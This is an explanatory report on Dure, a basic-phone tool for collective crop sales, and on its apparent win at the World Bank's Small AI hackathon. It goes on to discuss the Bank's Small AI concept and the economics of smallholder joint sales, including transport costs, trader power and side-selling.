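# Dure, the farm-sales tool that won the agriculture track of the World Bank's Small AI hackathon

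## The award, the winner and the tool

Dure is a tool to help smallholder farmers coordinate collective sales using basic mobile phones. Its developer, Moon Tae-yoon, a student at the University of Seoul, won the agriculture track of the World Bank Group's Small AI for Development Hackathon, a weekend contest held on 3–4 October 2026. "Small AI" is the Bank's name for low-cost applications that do one practical job where connectivity, devices and data are limited. Akello (2026) reported before the event, in *World Bank opens AI challenge for young African innovators*, that entrants had to choose agriculture, health or tourism and develop a working AI solution to a specific problem in that area. The three winners' prize was a trip to South Korea to present their work at the Global AI and Digital Summit, which the World Bank and two Korean ministries hosted in Seoul on 19–22 October.

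Searches in English and Korean found no published announcement of Moon's win, so the award and the description of Dure have not been independently confirmed. The World Bank's *Global AI and Digital Summit* (2026), the web page for the Seoul meeting, lists no winners, and its text on the hackathon predates the contest. Moon's field of study is unknown, as are any comments by him or the judges. It is also unclear whether he entered alone or in a team, whether he presented in Seoul, why he chose the name Dure, and whether the tool works by text message, dialled menu or voice call.

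*Dure* (두레) is an old word for a shared labour group in Korean farming villages. Households supplied workers who went from field to field together, especially when the rice needed transplanting or weeding. This helped the village finish work in a short season that a single household would have struggled to do in time. A collective sale is similar, except that farmers pool their harvest instead of their labour.

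A smallholder is a farmer who works a small plot, usually with family labour, and sells part of the harvest. Statisticians often define a small farm as one under two hectares, about three football pitches. Lowder, Sánchez and Bertini (2021), in *Which Farms Feed the World and Has Farmland Become More Concentrated?*, estimated that the world had more than 608 million farms, and that about 84 percent were smaller than that but covered only around 12 percent of farmland. The estimate uses national farm censuses, some many years old, and includes households that eat everything they grow, so it overstates the number of farmers who might use a sales service.

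Many people in poorer countries also have no internet connection. According to the call for entries, which the Asian Development Bank (ADB) posted on its site as *Small AI for Development Hackathon Challenge by World Bank*, over 2 billion people, about a quarter of humanity, are still offline. The call was for tools that work with limited connectivity and use familiar channels such as text and voice. Someone who is offline may still own a phone or share one with relatives. A basic phone makes calls and sends texts but does not run smartphone apps. A farmer can use one to reach an automated service in three ways.

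SMS, the text-message service, works on every mobile phone without an internet connection. The network holds a message until the recipient's phone is on and in range, so the sender and recipient don't have to be available at the same time. A single message can contain up to 160 characters in the Latin alphabet but only 70 in many other scripts, which leaves little room for explanation.

USSD is the system that runs the menus people open by dialling a short code, which typically starts with a star and ends with a hash sign. The network sends back a numbered list, the user replies with a number, and the next list appears. Many people know the format from checking their airtime balance. Unlike text messaging, USSD needs a live connection to the network throughout, and a user who hesitates too long may have to start again.

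Both of those depend on reading, but a voice menu is an automated call in which the user listens and answers by speaking or pressing keys. It suits people who read little or whose language is seldom written. However, listening to a list of options takes longer than scanning one, and somebody has to pay for the call.

Dure is designed for collective marketing. The basic transaction is a joint sale, in which several farmers pool their produce and sell it as one lot. Suppose three neighbours, each with a few sacks of maize, combine 200, 350 and 450 kilograms to make a tonne. If a buyer pays 30 cents a kilogram, they receive $300 and, before any costs, divide it into $60, $105 and $135 according to what each put in.

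The 30 cents is a farm-gate price if the buyer collects the maize at or near the farms. A trader in a distant town might offer 36 cents, but the neighbours would have to deliver the tonne themselves, and they would do better to sell at home if delivery cost more than 6 cents a kilogram.

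## How the hackathon was run and judged

A hackathon is a contest in which people build software in a day or two and show it to judges. The World Bank's Digital and AI Vice Presidency organised this one with the Development Economics Vice Presidency, which does research; Information and Technology Solutions, which runs the Bank's computer systems; and the Youth Summit, the Bank's event for young leaders worldwide. An outside organisation, Hack-Nation, ran the contest. According to the World Bank, Hack-Nation's work included handling applications, selecting participants and preparing them for the weekend.

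### Calendar and rules

Applications closed on 26 September, a week before entrants started building. Hack-Nation reviewed the applications and chose who could compete.

Akello reported that anyone aged 18 to 35 from a World Bank member country could apply, alone or in a team of up to four. ADB advertised the contest as open to young people in more than 150 countries. Each team member had to register separately, and all submissions had to be in English. Entrants submitted their work in one of the three tracks during the weekend of 3–4 October, and each track had one winner.

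Hack-Nation held its seventh Global AI Hackathon on the same two days. According to Hack-Nation's *Vienna Hub*, the invitation for participants in Austria, teams had 22 hours, from five on Saturday afternoon to three on Sunday afternoon. Finalists were to be notified on 8 October and pitch online on the 10th. The event had six to eight challenges, and the World Bank's may have been one of them, although the invitation does not name any. The two organisations had worked together before. Hack-Nation's *Final Pitches*, a notice for its fifth hackathon, lists the Bank among the supporters.

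The World Bank's summit page doesn't give the number of applicants or entries, so it is hard to judge how much the win means. Coming first out of five agriculture projects is a much smaller achievement than coming first out of two hundred. Similar events give a rough idea of the possible scale. Hack-Nation's third hackathon had over 1,000 participants and hundreds of projects, according to the Technical University of Munich's news item *Hack-Nation’s Global AI Hackathon*. A climate contest in September 2026 had nearly 700 registrations but only 75 projects, according to India Education Diary's *AI Disaster-Response Solution Wins the 2026 AI x City Climate Action Hackathon* (2026), partly because team members share a project and presumably also because some people who register never finish one. Split evenly across three tracks, 75 projects would be 25 in each.

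Searches turned up no names for the winners of the health and tourism tracks.

### What judges can check after a weekend

The judges were to assess entries on technical merit, development relevance, design and inclusivity. Akello's account of the rules includes no weights for these criteria, and the judges' names are unknown. The Bank may have supplied the judges, since the software company SAP supplied three for the challenge it sponsored at Hack-Nation's third event.

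It is harder to hide that a feature barely works when a judge can try it on a phone than when the judge only reads about it. Engineering for Change's *E4C AI Pilot Hackathon Official Rules* (2026), from another AI contest, describe two rounds. Junior judges read all the written submissions and choose 15 to 20 teams, and senior judges then watch those teams demonstrate their work and defend their decisions.

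Technical merit is the easiest of the four to test. A judge testing a tool for joint sales could send in the three neighbours' maize offers from the earlier example and check whether the software assembles a one-tonne lot and divides the payment correctly. The judge could then misspell the crop, send an offer twice, or withdraw one of the three offers after the buyer has agreed to a tonne. A weak prototype will fail some of these tests. Even a good one may still be running on a laptop that simulates a phone network, because a real dialling code requires an agreement with a phone company, which usually takes weeks or longer. The judge can therefore learn whether the logic works, but very little about how the service would cope with thousands of farmers in harvest week.

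A working prototype is also weaker evidence of a developer's skill than it was a few years ago. Hack-Nation offered teams at its own October event more than $200,000 worth of AI tools and credits, and one person can use such tools to build working software overnight. Judges therefore have a reason to give more weight to the choice of problem.

Judges assess that choice under development relevance. Entrants can support it with price records, interviews or published research, and a judge who knows farm markets can spot a tool for a problem that farmers do not have. But the judge is assessing whether an argument is plausible, and even a well-documented problem may have a cause that the tool does not address. For example, if farmers sell separately because they need cash on different days, a better way of combining their offers will not help much.

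To assess the design, a judge can count the steps from dialling to confirming a sale and check that each text message fits the character limit for its language. A better test is to hand the phone to someone who has never seen the tool and watch where they get stuck. Testing with an office worker in a quiet room is much less realistic than testing with a farmer who has a weak signal and a worn keypad, but it still catches the worst mistakes.

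Inclusivity concerns the people a tool might leave out, such as those who do not read, who share a phone with relatives, or who have no airtime left. A judge can see whether the developer has provided for each case, but it is harder to tell whether the provision works, especially when all submissions are in English. To test whether a voice menu understands spoken Hausa, someone on the panel has to speak Hausa to it, preferably in more than one accent.

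A weekend hackathon cannot show that farmers will use a tool or earn more from it, because there is no harvest to sell and the buyer is usually imaginary. To measure an effect on income, researchers would have to follow farmers through at least one selling season and compare them with similar farmers who did not have the service, since prices might have gone up anyway. The usual method is a randomised evaluation, in which chance decides who gets the tool first. The Center for Global Development's *A New Accelerator to Design and Study AI Applications in Global Development* gives two results from such tests in education and elsewhere. An evaluation in Nigeria found that students using an AI tutor gained the equivalent of nearly two years of typical schooling in six weeks, while one in Kenya found that the effects of AI were uneven. Judges would have had little basis for predicting that difference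 from demonstrations.

Moon's win is evidence that a panel preferred his entry to the others in its track, using criteria that favor a usable prototype and a sensible purpose.

### The prize and the Seoul summit

The organisers promised to pay reasonable travel, accommodation and event expenses for one representative of each winning team. Winners had to get their own visas, with a letter of support from the Bank. The summit began only fifteen days after the hackathon ended, and if the contest followed Hack-Nation's own calendar, the winners had about nine days. This would have been a serious obstacle for a winner who needed a visa for South Korea, but not for a Korean student at a university in Seoul, who also had little need for a flight.

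The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026) put attendance at the summit at around 900 people from some 160 countries, which the finance ministry called the biggest turnout since the Bank launched the event in 2024. In-person attendance was by invitation only, though the organisers streamed some sessions online. Akello reported that the winners would present in sessions devoted to their sectors, so the agriculture winner could expect an audience with some interest in farming. Hoshik Shin, the head of Tridge, a Korean food-trade information company, spoke on the summit's Small AI panel. A developer with a farm-sales tool could have made useful contacts at the summit.

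The contest's published terms offered winners a trip and a chance to present on stage, but no funding, mentoring or pilot. Hack-Nation invites the top one percent of teams at its own hackathon to join its Venture Lab, a programme for turning projects into companies. It is unclear whether the World Bank's winners could also join. In Seoul, South Korea's finance minister described plans for an AI hub with six development banks, including the World Bank, but the Korea Herald's report does not connect the hub with the hackathon.

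Some other contests pay for the next stage. ADB's *AI for Climate Resilience in Rural Areas*, a challenge whose partners included the World Bank's Technology & Innovation Lab, offered coaching and seed money for pilot tests without taking a share of the winner's company. In 2025, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) held a hackathon for residents of South Korea on foreign aid data. According to Seoul National University's *2025 UNDP Data Dive 해커톤*, each of three winning teams was to receive a development agreement worth 6 million won, roughly $4,000, and eight weeks to build its prototype. UNDP's *Call for Applications* for a challenge aimed at African student teams promises a stipend in instalments that depend on the quality of the students' work at each milestone.

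These arrangements are cheap compared with flying people to a summit, and they address the stage at which hackathon projects tend to fail. Promising money is not enough, however. South Africa's tourism department held a student hackathon in September 2025 and announced R1.2 million, roughly $70,000, to develop the three winning projects. Mawson (2026) found in *Tourism's R1.2m innovation promise stalls as new hackathon looms* that, more than a year later, none had reached the market and no tourism business had adopted one. The department was still designing the programme meant to support them and was about to hold a second hackathon with larger prizes.

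### Building for farmers in another country

The organisers particularly encouraged entrants from emerging economies, but the rules, as Akello reported them, gave those entrants no extra points or reserved places. South Korea is a World Bank member, so a student there aged 18 to 35 could enter on the same terms as one in Uganda.

The World Bank has set stricter rules for other contests. An earlier youth contest on water gave preference to people and teams from low- and middle-income countries. The *Judging Criteria* for a challenge run by GFDRR, the Bank's disaster-risk facility, favoured proposals that consulted users and involved partners in developing countries "on an equal basis". Either rule would have suited the Small AI hackathon. The second would have been fairer to someone like Moon, a student in Seoul, because he could have met it without moving, by finding a partner who works with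 farmers.

It is a little awkward for a prize in small AI to go to a student in a rich country, because there is a good case for preferring local developers. A stranger to a district may not know that people there sell maize by the tin and not by the kilogram, or that the trader who buys the crop also lends money before the harvest. Such facts can make a well-built tool useless, and an outsider has no reason to ask about them. Somebody also has to answer the phone when a payment goes missing months after the contest. It also matters who gains the experience of building the tool. The App Inventor Foundation's *World Bank Group Innovation Award for “Small AI in a Suitcase”* describes a project, honoured by the Bank in 2026, that aims to let more people create technology as well as consume it. In a July 2026 blog post, the World Bank itself wrote that the opportunity in small AI "belongs to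 local entrepreneurs".

On the other hand, much of the work is the same everywhere. A developer in Seoul can write software to add up offers, divide a payment and keep a menu short as well as one in Kampala can. A sound core that local groups can adapt would save each of them from building its own. Foreign developers have also succeeded before. Vodafone, a British company, worked with its Kenyan affiliate Safaricom to develop M-Pesa, the mobile-money service that spread across Kenya. It was designed for repaying small loans, but in a pilot that began in 2005, Kenyans started using it to send money to one another, and it launched for that purpose in 2007. The foreign developers learned that they had misjudged what people wanted by testing the service with Kenyans before the launch.

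Developers can fail even when they live in the same country as their users. The South African winners were students at South African institutions who built for the country's tourism industry, but businesses there did not adopt their work. A programmer in a capital city may know as little about selling maize as one abroad.

A developer's distance from users seems to matter most when choosing the problem and the terms of the sale, and much less when writing the code. Time with users can make up for much of this distance. *Handong Global University expands global learning through overseas projects* (Park, 2026) describes a Korean university that has sent 460 students and staff abroad for course credit since 2024, to work on problems in the communities that have them. A two-day hackathon is too short for such a visit, so any contact with farmers has to happen before or after the weekend. It is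 not known whether Moon spoke to any farmers, or which country he had in mind.

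## What the World Bank means by Small AI

The hackathon took its name from an idea the World Bank had been promoting for about a year. *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), a World Bank brief from April, describes small AI as "practical, affordable solutions that run on everyday devices" and solve specific local problems where infrastructure and skills are limited. Other versions of the definition are stricter or looser, so a tool can meet one but not another.

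### How the definition widened

In the technology industry, "small AI" usually means a small model. A model is the part of an AI system that has learned from data, and engineers measure its size in parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned.

World Bank staff gave the term a broader sense in 2025. In the blog post *Small AI, big impact*, Sangbu Kim, the Bank's vice president for digital, and Christine Zhenwei Qiang, a director in the same department, contrasted small AI with "Big AI" that needs vast data sets and supercomputers. Qiang and Yan Liu wrote in the overview of the Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* that a small AI tool serves a particular field or place, relies on a small specialised data set, can run offline on the user's own device, adapts an existing model to its purpose, and costs little to run. They counted large language models, such as those behind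 ChatGPT, as big AI.

Ajay Banga, the Bank's president, took the idea to a wider audience. In Davos in January 2026, he told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that a debate focused on large Western systems would lose the "hearts and minds of emerging markets". Four months later, at a technology summit in Singapore, he described small AI as software that runs locally on inexpensive hardware, speaks local languages and solves daily problems, according to the Daily Excelsior's *World Bank chief backs ‘Small AI’ for farmers, rural communities* (2026). His example was a farmer in Uttar Pradesh who photographs a diseased leaf with an old phone and gets advice on treating it. Tabla (2026) reported his view that large language models are effectively out of reach for most of the developing world, which lacks the computing power, electricity, data and skilled users they require.

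The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August 2026, defines Small AI much more loosely. A model may be small or do only one narrow job, but it may also be very large and run in a distant data centre, as long as people can reach it by call or text from a basic phone. "Small" can therefore describe the task, the cost, the device or the model, and a tool is often small in only some of these respects.

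Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop disease from a photo of a leaf, uses a small model for a single task and works offline. But it needs a smartphone, so a farmer with a basic phone cannot use it. Ask Viamo Anything lets a caller with a basic phone dial a local number, ask a question aloud and hear an answer generated by a large model in a data centre. The service's computers connect to the internet, so the caller doesn't need to.

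Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, also uses a large model but costs only about $5 per student. In a randomised trial, two half-hour sessions a week for eight months raised scores by roughly a year's worth of learning. The Bank's accounts differ on what phone a pupil needs. According to the 2026 report, Rori works by text message on basic phones, but Kim and Qiang wrote that it uses WhatsApp, which needs an internet connection and a phone that can run the app.

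Given these examples, Banga's argument in Singapore is only half right. Training one of the most advanced models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than most poor countries can afford, but using one costs much less. The World Bank reports that the price of output at the level of the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 to a few cents between 2022 and 2024. A village service can pay by the message to use a large model, although it then depends on the model's owner.

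### A checklist for small AI

The different versions of the Bank's definition overlap enough to suggest five questions to ask about any tool. Nuru and Ask Viamo Anything are the Bank's examples of Small AI. The answers for Dure are based on the only available description of it, which is brief.

| Question | Nuru | Ask Viamo Anything | Dure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it do one task? | Yes, it diagnoses crop disease | No, it answers questions on health, farming, education and more | Yes, it coordinates joint sales |
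| Does it use local data? | Yes, photos of diseased leaves | Unclear | Unknown, though it would need local crops, units and prices |
| Does it cope with weak connectivity? | Yes, it works offline | Yes, but the caller needs a phone signal | Probably, if farmers have a phone signal |
| Does it run on a cheap device? | Only on a phone that runs apps | Yes, a basic phone | Yes, a basic phone |
| Is the channel familiar? | Partly, since users must learn an app | Yes, a voice call | Probably, whether by text, menu or voice |

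Nuru has benefited from its narrow focus. According to the World Bank, it diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural extension officers, the advisers who visit farms. Ask Viamo Anything plainly fails the first question, yet the Bank presents it as a good way to build for places with few resources. Conversation records from Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia suggest that callers like its breadth. New users typically had one round of conversation on one or two topics, while those who had used the service five to ten times had about five rounds on three to five topics. Some of that difference may arise only because disappointed users stopped calling.

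Dure appears to fit the definition well, but none of the five questions covers whether a tool needs AI. Ordinary software can add up offers of maize and divide a payment. Nobody has reported what the AI in Dure does, although a model could, for example, read messages that farmers write in their own words. If a numbered menu worked as well, leaving out the model would make the service cheaper and easier to check.

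### The case for small tools

The World Bank starts from the 2.2 billion people who are offline, whom most AI products cannot reach. It notes that low-income countries account for less than one percent of ChatGPT use. Lack of coverage explains only a little of this. According to the Bank, 3.4 billion people do not use mobile internet, but only 300 million of them have no coverage. The other 3.1 billion or so live within range of a mobile broadband signal but do not use it, because of cost and other reasons. A service that works by text or voice is most useful to this larger group, who may not have a smartphone or money for data.

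Smaller models also use less power and cost less per use. An organisation that runs an open model (one whose developer has published its parameters) on its own hardware pays no fee per use and can keep its users' data in the country. Indermit Gill, then the World Bank's chief economist, said in the Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. *Small AI, Big Results*, a United Nations University blog post, also argues for task-focused tools, on the grounds that the infrastructure and talent behind the largest models shut many people out.

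The World Bank's fact sheet *Harnessing Artificial intelligence for Agricultural Transformation* summarises the Bank's report of 60 farming case studies. In Ethiopia, a tool that tailored fertiliser advice to local conditions raised wheat yields by up to 38 percent. Chilli farmers in an Indian project grew 21 percent more, used 9 percent less pesticide and doubled their incomes.

The figures given as "up to" are the best results, not typical ones, and some of the other figures come from the companies concerned. For instance, the claim that Boomitra's soil-carbon platform cut measurement costs by 90 percent comes from Boomitra itself. The cases in the fact sheet are about growing crops, insuring them, borrowing money or measuring soil. None is about farmers selling a harvest together, so they provide little evidence for a tool like Dure.

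### The jobs argument

The Bank also ties its work on AI to a shortage of jobs. In *Remarks by World Bank Group President Ajay Banga at the AgriConnect Flagship* (2025), Banga said that about 1.2 billion young people in developing countries would come of age over the next 10 to 15 years, but that only 400 million new jobs would be created on current trends. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay gave the Bank's figure as 420 million jobs over "the next decade". Business Today's *Job crisis to get worse* (2026) reports that Banga, in Davos, spoke of people reaching 18 over 12 to 15 years.

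The figure of 1.2 billion is sound for a ten-year period. In *The Global Jobs Challenge*, a World Bank note, Chrimes, Kose and Stamm (2026) counted the people in developing economies who will be aged 15 to 24 in 2035, all of whom will turn 15 in the decade before that. Over 330 million of them will live in Sub-Saharan Africa. The total averages about 120 million a year, so the number over 15 years would be closer to 1.8 billion.

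The jobs figure is less reliable. The difference between 400 and 420 million is probably rounding, but the number seems to describe how many of these young people will be working, not how many jobs will be created. The Center for Global Development's *A Surplus of Workers, a Shortage of Jobs* gives the breakdown from a World Bank report. By 2035, just over 400 million would have a job, around 500 million would still be in education or training, and some 300 million would be neither working nor in education or training. S4YE's *The Global Challenge*, a page from a youth employment programme, gives the same split for 2033. Subtracting 400 million from 1.2 billion therefore leaves a gap of 800 million, most of whom would still be in education or training.

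The World Bank's *What four charts reveal about the global jobs challenge* points out that those students will eventually want work. It also cautions that any estimate of the jobs needed depends on guesses about growth and hiring that nobody can verify so far ahead. The shortage is serious even at 300 million, but the popular figure overstates it.

It is also a weak argument for small AI in particular. The Center for Global Development notes that an extra percentage point of economic growth in developing economies adds only about 0.2 points to employment growth, half the rate in rich ones. A phone service that gets a farmer a better price helps someone who already has work. A more modest claim in the Bank's 2026 report suits such tools better: AI could make people more productive in 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and automate only 4.5 percent.

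### Objections and replies

Some critics worry that poor countries are being offered a lesser technology. In *What the Global South Teaches Silicon Valley About Deploying AI Responsibly*, Alonge (2026), an AI entrepreneur whose team works on detecting fake medicines, called the concept correct but its framing "dangerous", and urged people to stop equating small with simple. Several Asian governments want more than small tools. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were trying to build their own AI industries, and Jon Omund Revhaug, Asia head of the telecoms company Telenor, saw "ample opportunity" for smaller countries to do so. *Small AI to Big AI* (Choi, 2026), a World Bank economist's slide presentation, described policy in South Korea, the co-host of the Seoul summit, as centred on big AI.

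The World Bank replies that a tool need only be good enough for its job. For example, a small model adapted to the task beat a far bigger one at spotting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter. The Bank also concedes that small models do worse on complex or open-ended tasks and fail more often in unfamiliar conditions. One screening tool for diabetic eye disease rejected over a fifth of nurses' photos because the lighting in their clinic differed from the lighting in the tool's training photos. The objection is therefore stronger in medicine than in farm sales, where a person can check the sums.

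The concern about dependence on foreign companies is harder to answer. The World Bank warned in 2025 that smaller economies risk "perpetual dependence on foreign AI solutions". CSIS, a Washington think tank, asked in *From Divide to Delivery* whether AI would be designed with poorer countries or merely delivered to them. It noted that India generates about a fifth of the world's data but has only around 3 percent of global data-centre capacity.

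Open models give a service some protection from the companies that develop them. PROMPTS, a Kenyan service that answers mothers' health questions by text, runs on its own server with a Swahili model adapted from one that the American company Meta released. Meta cannot raise the price of the copy PROMPTS already has, whereas the owner of a rented closed model can change its price or withdraw the model. But PROMPTS still relies on foreign developers for better models, and the World Bank found that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

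Another problem is that some pilots never grow, and Bank staff disagree about the cause. In a blog post, the World Bank said that "the technology is not the constraint" and that entrepreneurs need a better ecosystem around them. In its August press release, it said the bigger challenge was knowing which pilots deliver results. The evidence better supports the second explanation. According to the 2026 report, only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. A Kenyan AI assistant for small businesses helped only the owners who were already doing well, which its makers could not have learned by counting users.

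Even a tool that works may lack paying customers, because the people it helps are poor. The Bank wants governments to help by opening their data, providing computing power and buying tools that suit local conditions. At a summit in India in February 2026, World Bank speaker Illango recommended copying proven pilots and keeping a shared record of them, according to Digital Watch's *How Small AI Solutions Are Creating Big Social Change*. PROMPTS shows that growth is possible, with more than 3 million users enrolled. In a trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, women with access to it sought care more often.

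Roads, electricity and credit may matter more than Small AI, and much of the evidence comes from the Bank's own staff. Less than half the population of low-income countries has electricity. According to the 2026 report, a country can skip landline telephones and go straight to mobiles, but can hardly skip power or the internet on its way to AI. *World Bank Chief 'Not Certain' Developing Nations Can Leapfrog With AI* (Harris, 2025) reported that Banga was unsure AI would let poor countries speed up their move to digital services. Chrimes and colleagues wrote that many small farmers lack access to markets and inputs such as fertiliser. The Bank plans to more than double its support for agribusiness, to $9 billion a year, and digital tools are listed alongside land rights, irrigation, finance and producer organisations.

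The Bank answers that small tools can start with what people already have while the slower work goes on. That is reasonable, as long as nobody treats the tools as a substitute for that work. A farm-sales service that finds a buyer for a tonne of maize by text message still cannot get a lorry up a flooded track or lend farmers money until the buyer pays.

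## When selling together pays a small farmer

Most Ugandan farmers sell at harvest to traders who come to the farm (Hill, Maruyama and colleagues, *Strengthening producer organizations to increase market access of smallholder farmers in Uganda*, 2021). For someone with a few bags, this is usually the best deal available, because a lorry costs about the same to hire whether it carries three bags or sixty. In western Kenya, hiring one costs $250 a day, or about 18 percent of the country's annual output per person (Bergquist and Dinerstein, *Competition and Entry in Agricultural Markets*, 2020).

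Ugandan coffee growers behave much as one would expect given these costs. In *Selling at the Farmgate or Traveling to Market*, Fafchamps and Hill (2005) found that growers were more likely to take their coffee to market when they had a lot of it and the market was close. Wealthy growers were less likely to make the trip unless they had a lot to sell, perhaps because their time was worth more.

A farmer who sells from home depends on whichever traders come by, and on some days that may be only one. A farmer who turns down a poor offer has to wait for another. Few small farms have a dry, sealed store, so mould and weevils start to spoil the maize during the wait, and bills the family put off until harvest fall due.

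Hill and colleagues asked 844 members of Ugandan producer groups why they had sold where they did. Members cited an emergency or other need to sell quickly for 42 percent of sales to traders but only 1 percent of sales through the group, where the usual reason was a better price. The groups paid three days after delivery on average, but members also had to wait for the group to start collecting, so the median time from harvest to sale was 11 days through the group and 6 days with a trader.

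### Twenty farmers and one lorry

Suppose twenty farmers, each with 300 kilograms of maize, sell together. The farm-gate price is $0.22 per kilogram, a buyer in town pays $0.30, and a lorry that can carry all six tonnes costs $180.

Each farmer who sells alone at the farm gate earns $66. A farmer who hired the lorry alone would get $90 for the maize in town but pay the driver $180, losing $90. If all twenty share the lorry, the buyer pays $1,800, the driver takes $180, and each farmer earns $81. That is 27 cents a kilogram after transport, 5 cents more than at the farm gate.

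The result depends on how many farmers take part. Call that number n, the kilograms each one brings q, and the cost of the lorry F. The group earns n × q × town price − F by going to town and n × q × farm-gate price by staying at home. The trip therefore pays when

n > F / (q × (town price − farm-gate price))

In the example, each farmer's maize is worth $24 more in town than at home. Since 180 divided by 24 is 7.5, the group needs at least eight farmers.

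| Farmers sharing the lorry | Lorry cost each | Each farmer earns | Compared with $66 at the farm gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180.00 | −$90.00 | $156.00 less |
| 7 | $25.71 | $64.29 | $1.71 less |
| 8 | $22.50 | $67.50 | $1.50 more |
| 12 | $15.00 | $75.00 | $9.00 more |
| 20 | $9.00 | $81.00 | $15.00 more |

Farmers rarely have equal harvests, so total weight is a better guide than the number of farmers. This lorry pays for itself once it carries more than 2,250 kilograms. If each farmer had only 50 kilograms to spare, the group would need more than 45 members. A remote village that had to pay $400 for the lorry would need 17 farmers with 300 kilograms each.

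Market fees, spilled grain and payment for an organiser also raise the minimum. If these costs came to 2 cents a kilogram, ten farmers would only break even. A smaller vehicle lowers the minimum. Three farmers could fill most of a one-tonne pickup, and if it cost $50 they would earn about $73 each.

### How much power traders have

The 8-cent difference between the farm-gate price and the town price covers a trader's costs and profit. If most of it is cost, a group can gain only by moving maize more cheaply than professional traders do. If much of it is profit, the group can take some of that profit, or get a better price at the farm gate by threatening to hire a lorry.

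Bergquist and Dinerstein ran three experiments in Kenyan maize markets, where the median number of traders was three. They first paid every trader in some markets a subsidy for each kilogram sold over a month. Traders passed on only 22 percent of it to customers through lower prices. Either weak competition or the way customers respond to prices could explain this, so the researchers also gave customers random discounts and recorded how much they bought. Together, the results suggested that the traders in a market were acting like a single monopolist. Their median markup was 39 percent, but after fixed costs the median trader kept only 12 percent of revenue as profit.

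Thirty percent of traders said they had an explicit price agreement with others, but 72 percent worked in a market where at least one trader reported an agreement that day. In the third experiment, payments to traders who entered new markets increased the number of traders by about 16 percent but hardly changed prices. Competition increased where the newcomers had no previous connections in the market, but those traders were less willing to enter. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Bergquist still favoured making entry easier, possibly through digital clearinghouses, over cracking down on traders.

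These experiments measured what traders charge their maize customers, but a trader with power over customers may still have to compete for farmers' crops. *Competition in Agricultural Markets* (Casaburi and Reed, 2017) cites a survey of research on sub-Saharan Africa that called the evidence on competition "remarkably thin" and found strong competition in the few cases where the evidence allowed a conclusion. A group that cuts out the trader therefore may not gain a 39 percent markup.

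Traders may also lend farmers money as well as buy their crops. Bergquist and Dinerstein describe an experiment by Casaburi and Reed in Sierra Leone, in which some cocoa traders received a subsidy. The traders passed little of it on to farmers as higher prices but more of it as credit. A farmer who relies on a trader for loans risks losing them by joining a group, and the sums in the table don't include that risk.

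### How a trader can break up a group

Side-selling means promising produce to the group and then selling it to another buyer. If a trader arrives in the village on the morning of the joint sale and offers 25 cents, each farmer could get $75 in cash for their maize, compared with $81 later if everyone stays with the group. Using 25 cents in the formula instead of 22 also raises the minimum from eight farmers to thirteen. A farmer who expects eight neighbours to accept the trader's offer has no financial reason to refuse it, because the group would then be too small.

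If thirteen farmers sell to the trader and the other seven send the lorry anyway, those seven earn about $64 each, less than if they had never joined the group. The trader pays $117 more for the thirteen farmers' maize than at the usual price, but can recover that money later if the group gives up and the price falls back to 22 cents.

The decision therefore depends on what farmers believe about one another. *Cheap Talk and Coordination in the Lab and in the Field* (Aflagah, Bernard and Viceisza, 2019) models a joint sale as a game. A farmer who sells through the group receives a high price H if the group collects enough and a low price L if it doesn't, while a farmer who sells to a trader receives a price M in between. So a farmer who cares only about average earnings should stay with the group if the chance of it collecting enough is greater than (M − L) / (H − L).

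In the maize example, H is 27 cents. Suppose L is 20 cents, because a farmer left with unsold maize a week later has to take whatever price is offered. If the trader pays 22 cents, the farmer should stay if the group has more than a 29 percent chance of success. If the trader pays 25 cents, that chance has to be more than 71 percent.

Aflagah and colleagues cite a survey of 27 groundnut cooperatives in Senegal. Nearly all members thought selling together could ease their marketing problems, but 67 percent expected other members to bypass the group. Only 11 of the cooperatives had made a joint sale in 2011, and only half of their members took part.

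Studies of cooperatives estimate side-selling at 12 to 55 percent, according to Pitts, Boyd and Storer's *Unpacking Side-Selling* (2024). They worked with Batsil Maya, a coffee cooperative in southern Mexico that sets its price each October. After the pandemic, the world price stayed above the cooperative's price for a long period, and deliveries fell by half during 2021 and 2022. Batsil Maya requires members to sell all their coffee through it, but it cannot enforce the rule and does not know how much each member harvests. Most of the fall came from members who kept delivering but brought less.

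Pitts and colleagues then had coffee growers play 60 rounds of a game, dividing a harvest between a buyer with a fixed price and one whose price varied. On average, the growers sold 82 percent of their harvest to the fixed-price buyer, and 21 percent of growers sold that buyer everything in every round. This is encouraging for a cooperative that guarantees its price. But if a village sends a lorry to town hoping for 30 cents, farmers may prefer the trader at the gate, whose cash is certain. Such a village would benefit from agreeing a price with the town buyer before it collects any maize.

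Disloyalty only partly explains side-selling. *Liquidity, scale economies and shocks* (Keenan, Fort and Vargas, 2021) found that in Peru, members' need for cash, their attitude to risk and the fixed costs of selling privately all influenced whether they sold coffee outside their cooperatives. Side-selling also harms the members who stay loyal. Benos, Sergaki and colleagues (2024) surveyed 128 members of four Greek fruit cooperatives and found that it reduced the benefits members saw in belonging.

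### Remedies and what they cost

A deposit would solve the problem in the example. If each of the twenty farmers pays $9 in advance and loses it if they don't deliver, the group has the full $180 for the lorry whoever turns up. A farmer who delivers then receives the full town price, so the trader has to offer more than 30 cents to tempt anyone away. The farmers who stay in the group still earn $81 each, however many leave.

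However, $9 is more than an eighth of what a farmer would earn at the farm gate, and the group has to collect it before the harvest, when families have the least to spare. Members have to trust whoever holds the money. The group also needs a rule for a farmer whose crop fails, and it may be hard to tell a failed crop from one the farmer sold to a trader at night.

Paying farmers part of the price on delivery deals with their need for cash. Hill and colleagues tested this with 167 Ugandan coffee and maize groups that already sold some of their crop jointly but struggled to get members to take part. They randomly assigned the groups to receive money for these advances, text messages reporting the final sale, both, or neither. The advances averaged 30 percent of the final price. Members were 24 to 28 percentage points more likely to sell through their group if it received only the money for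 advances than if it received neither.

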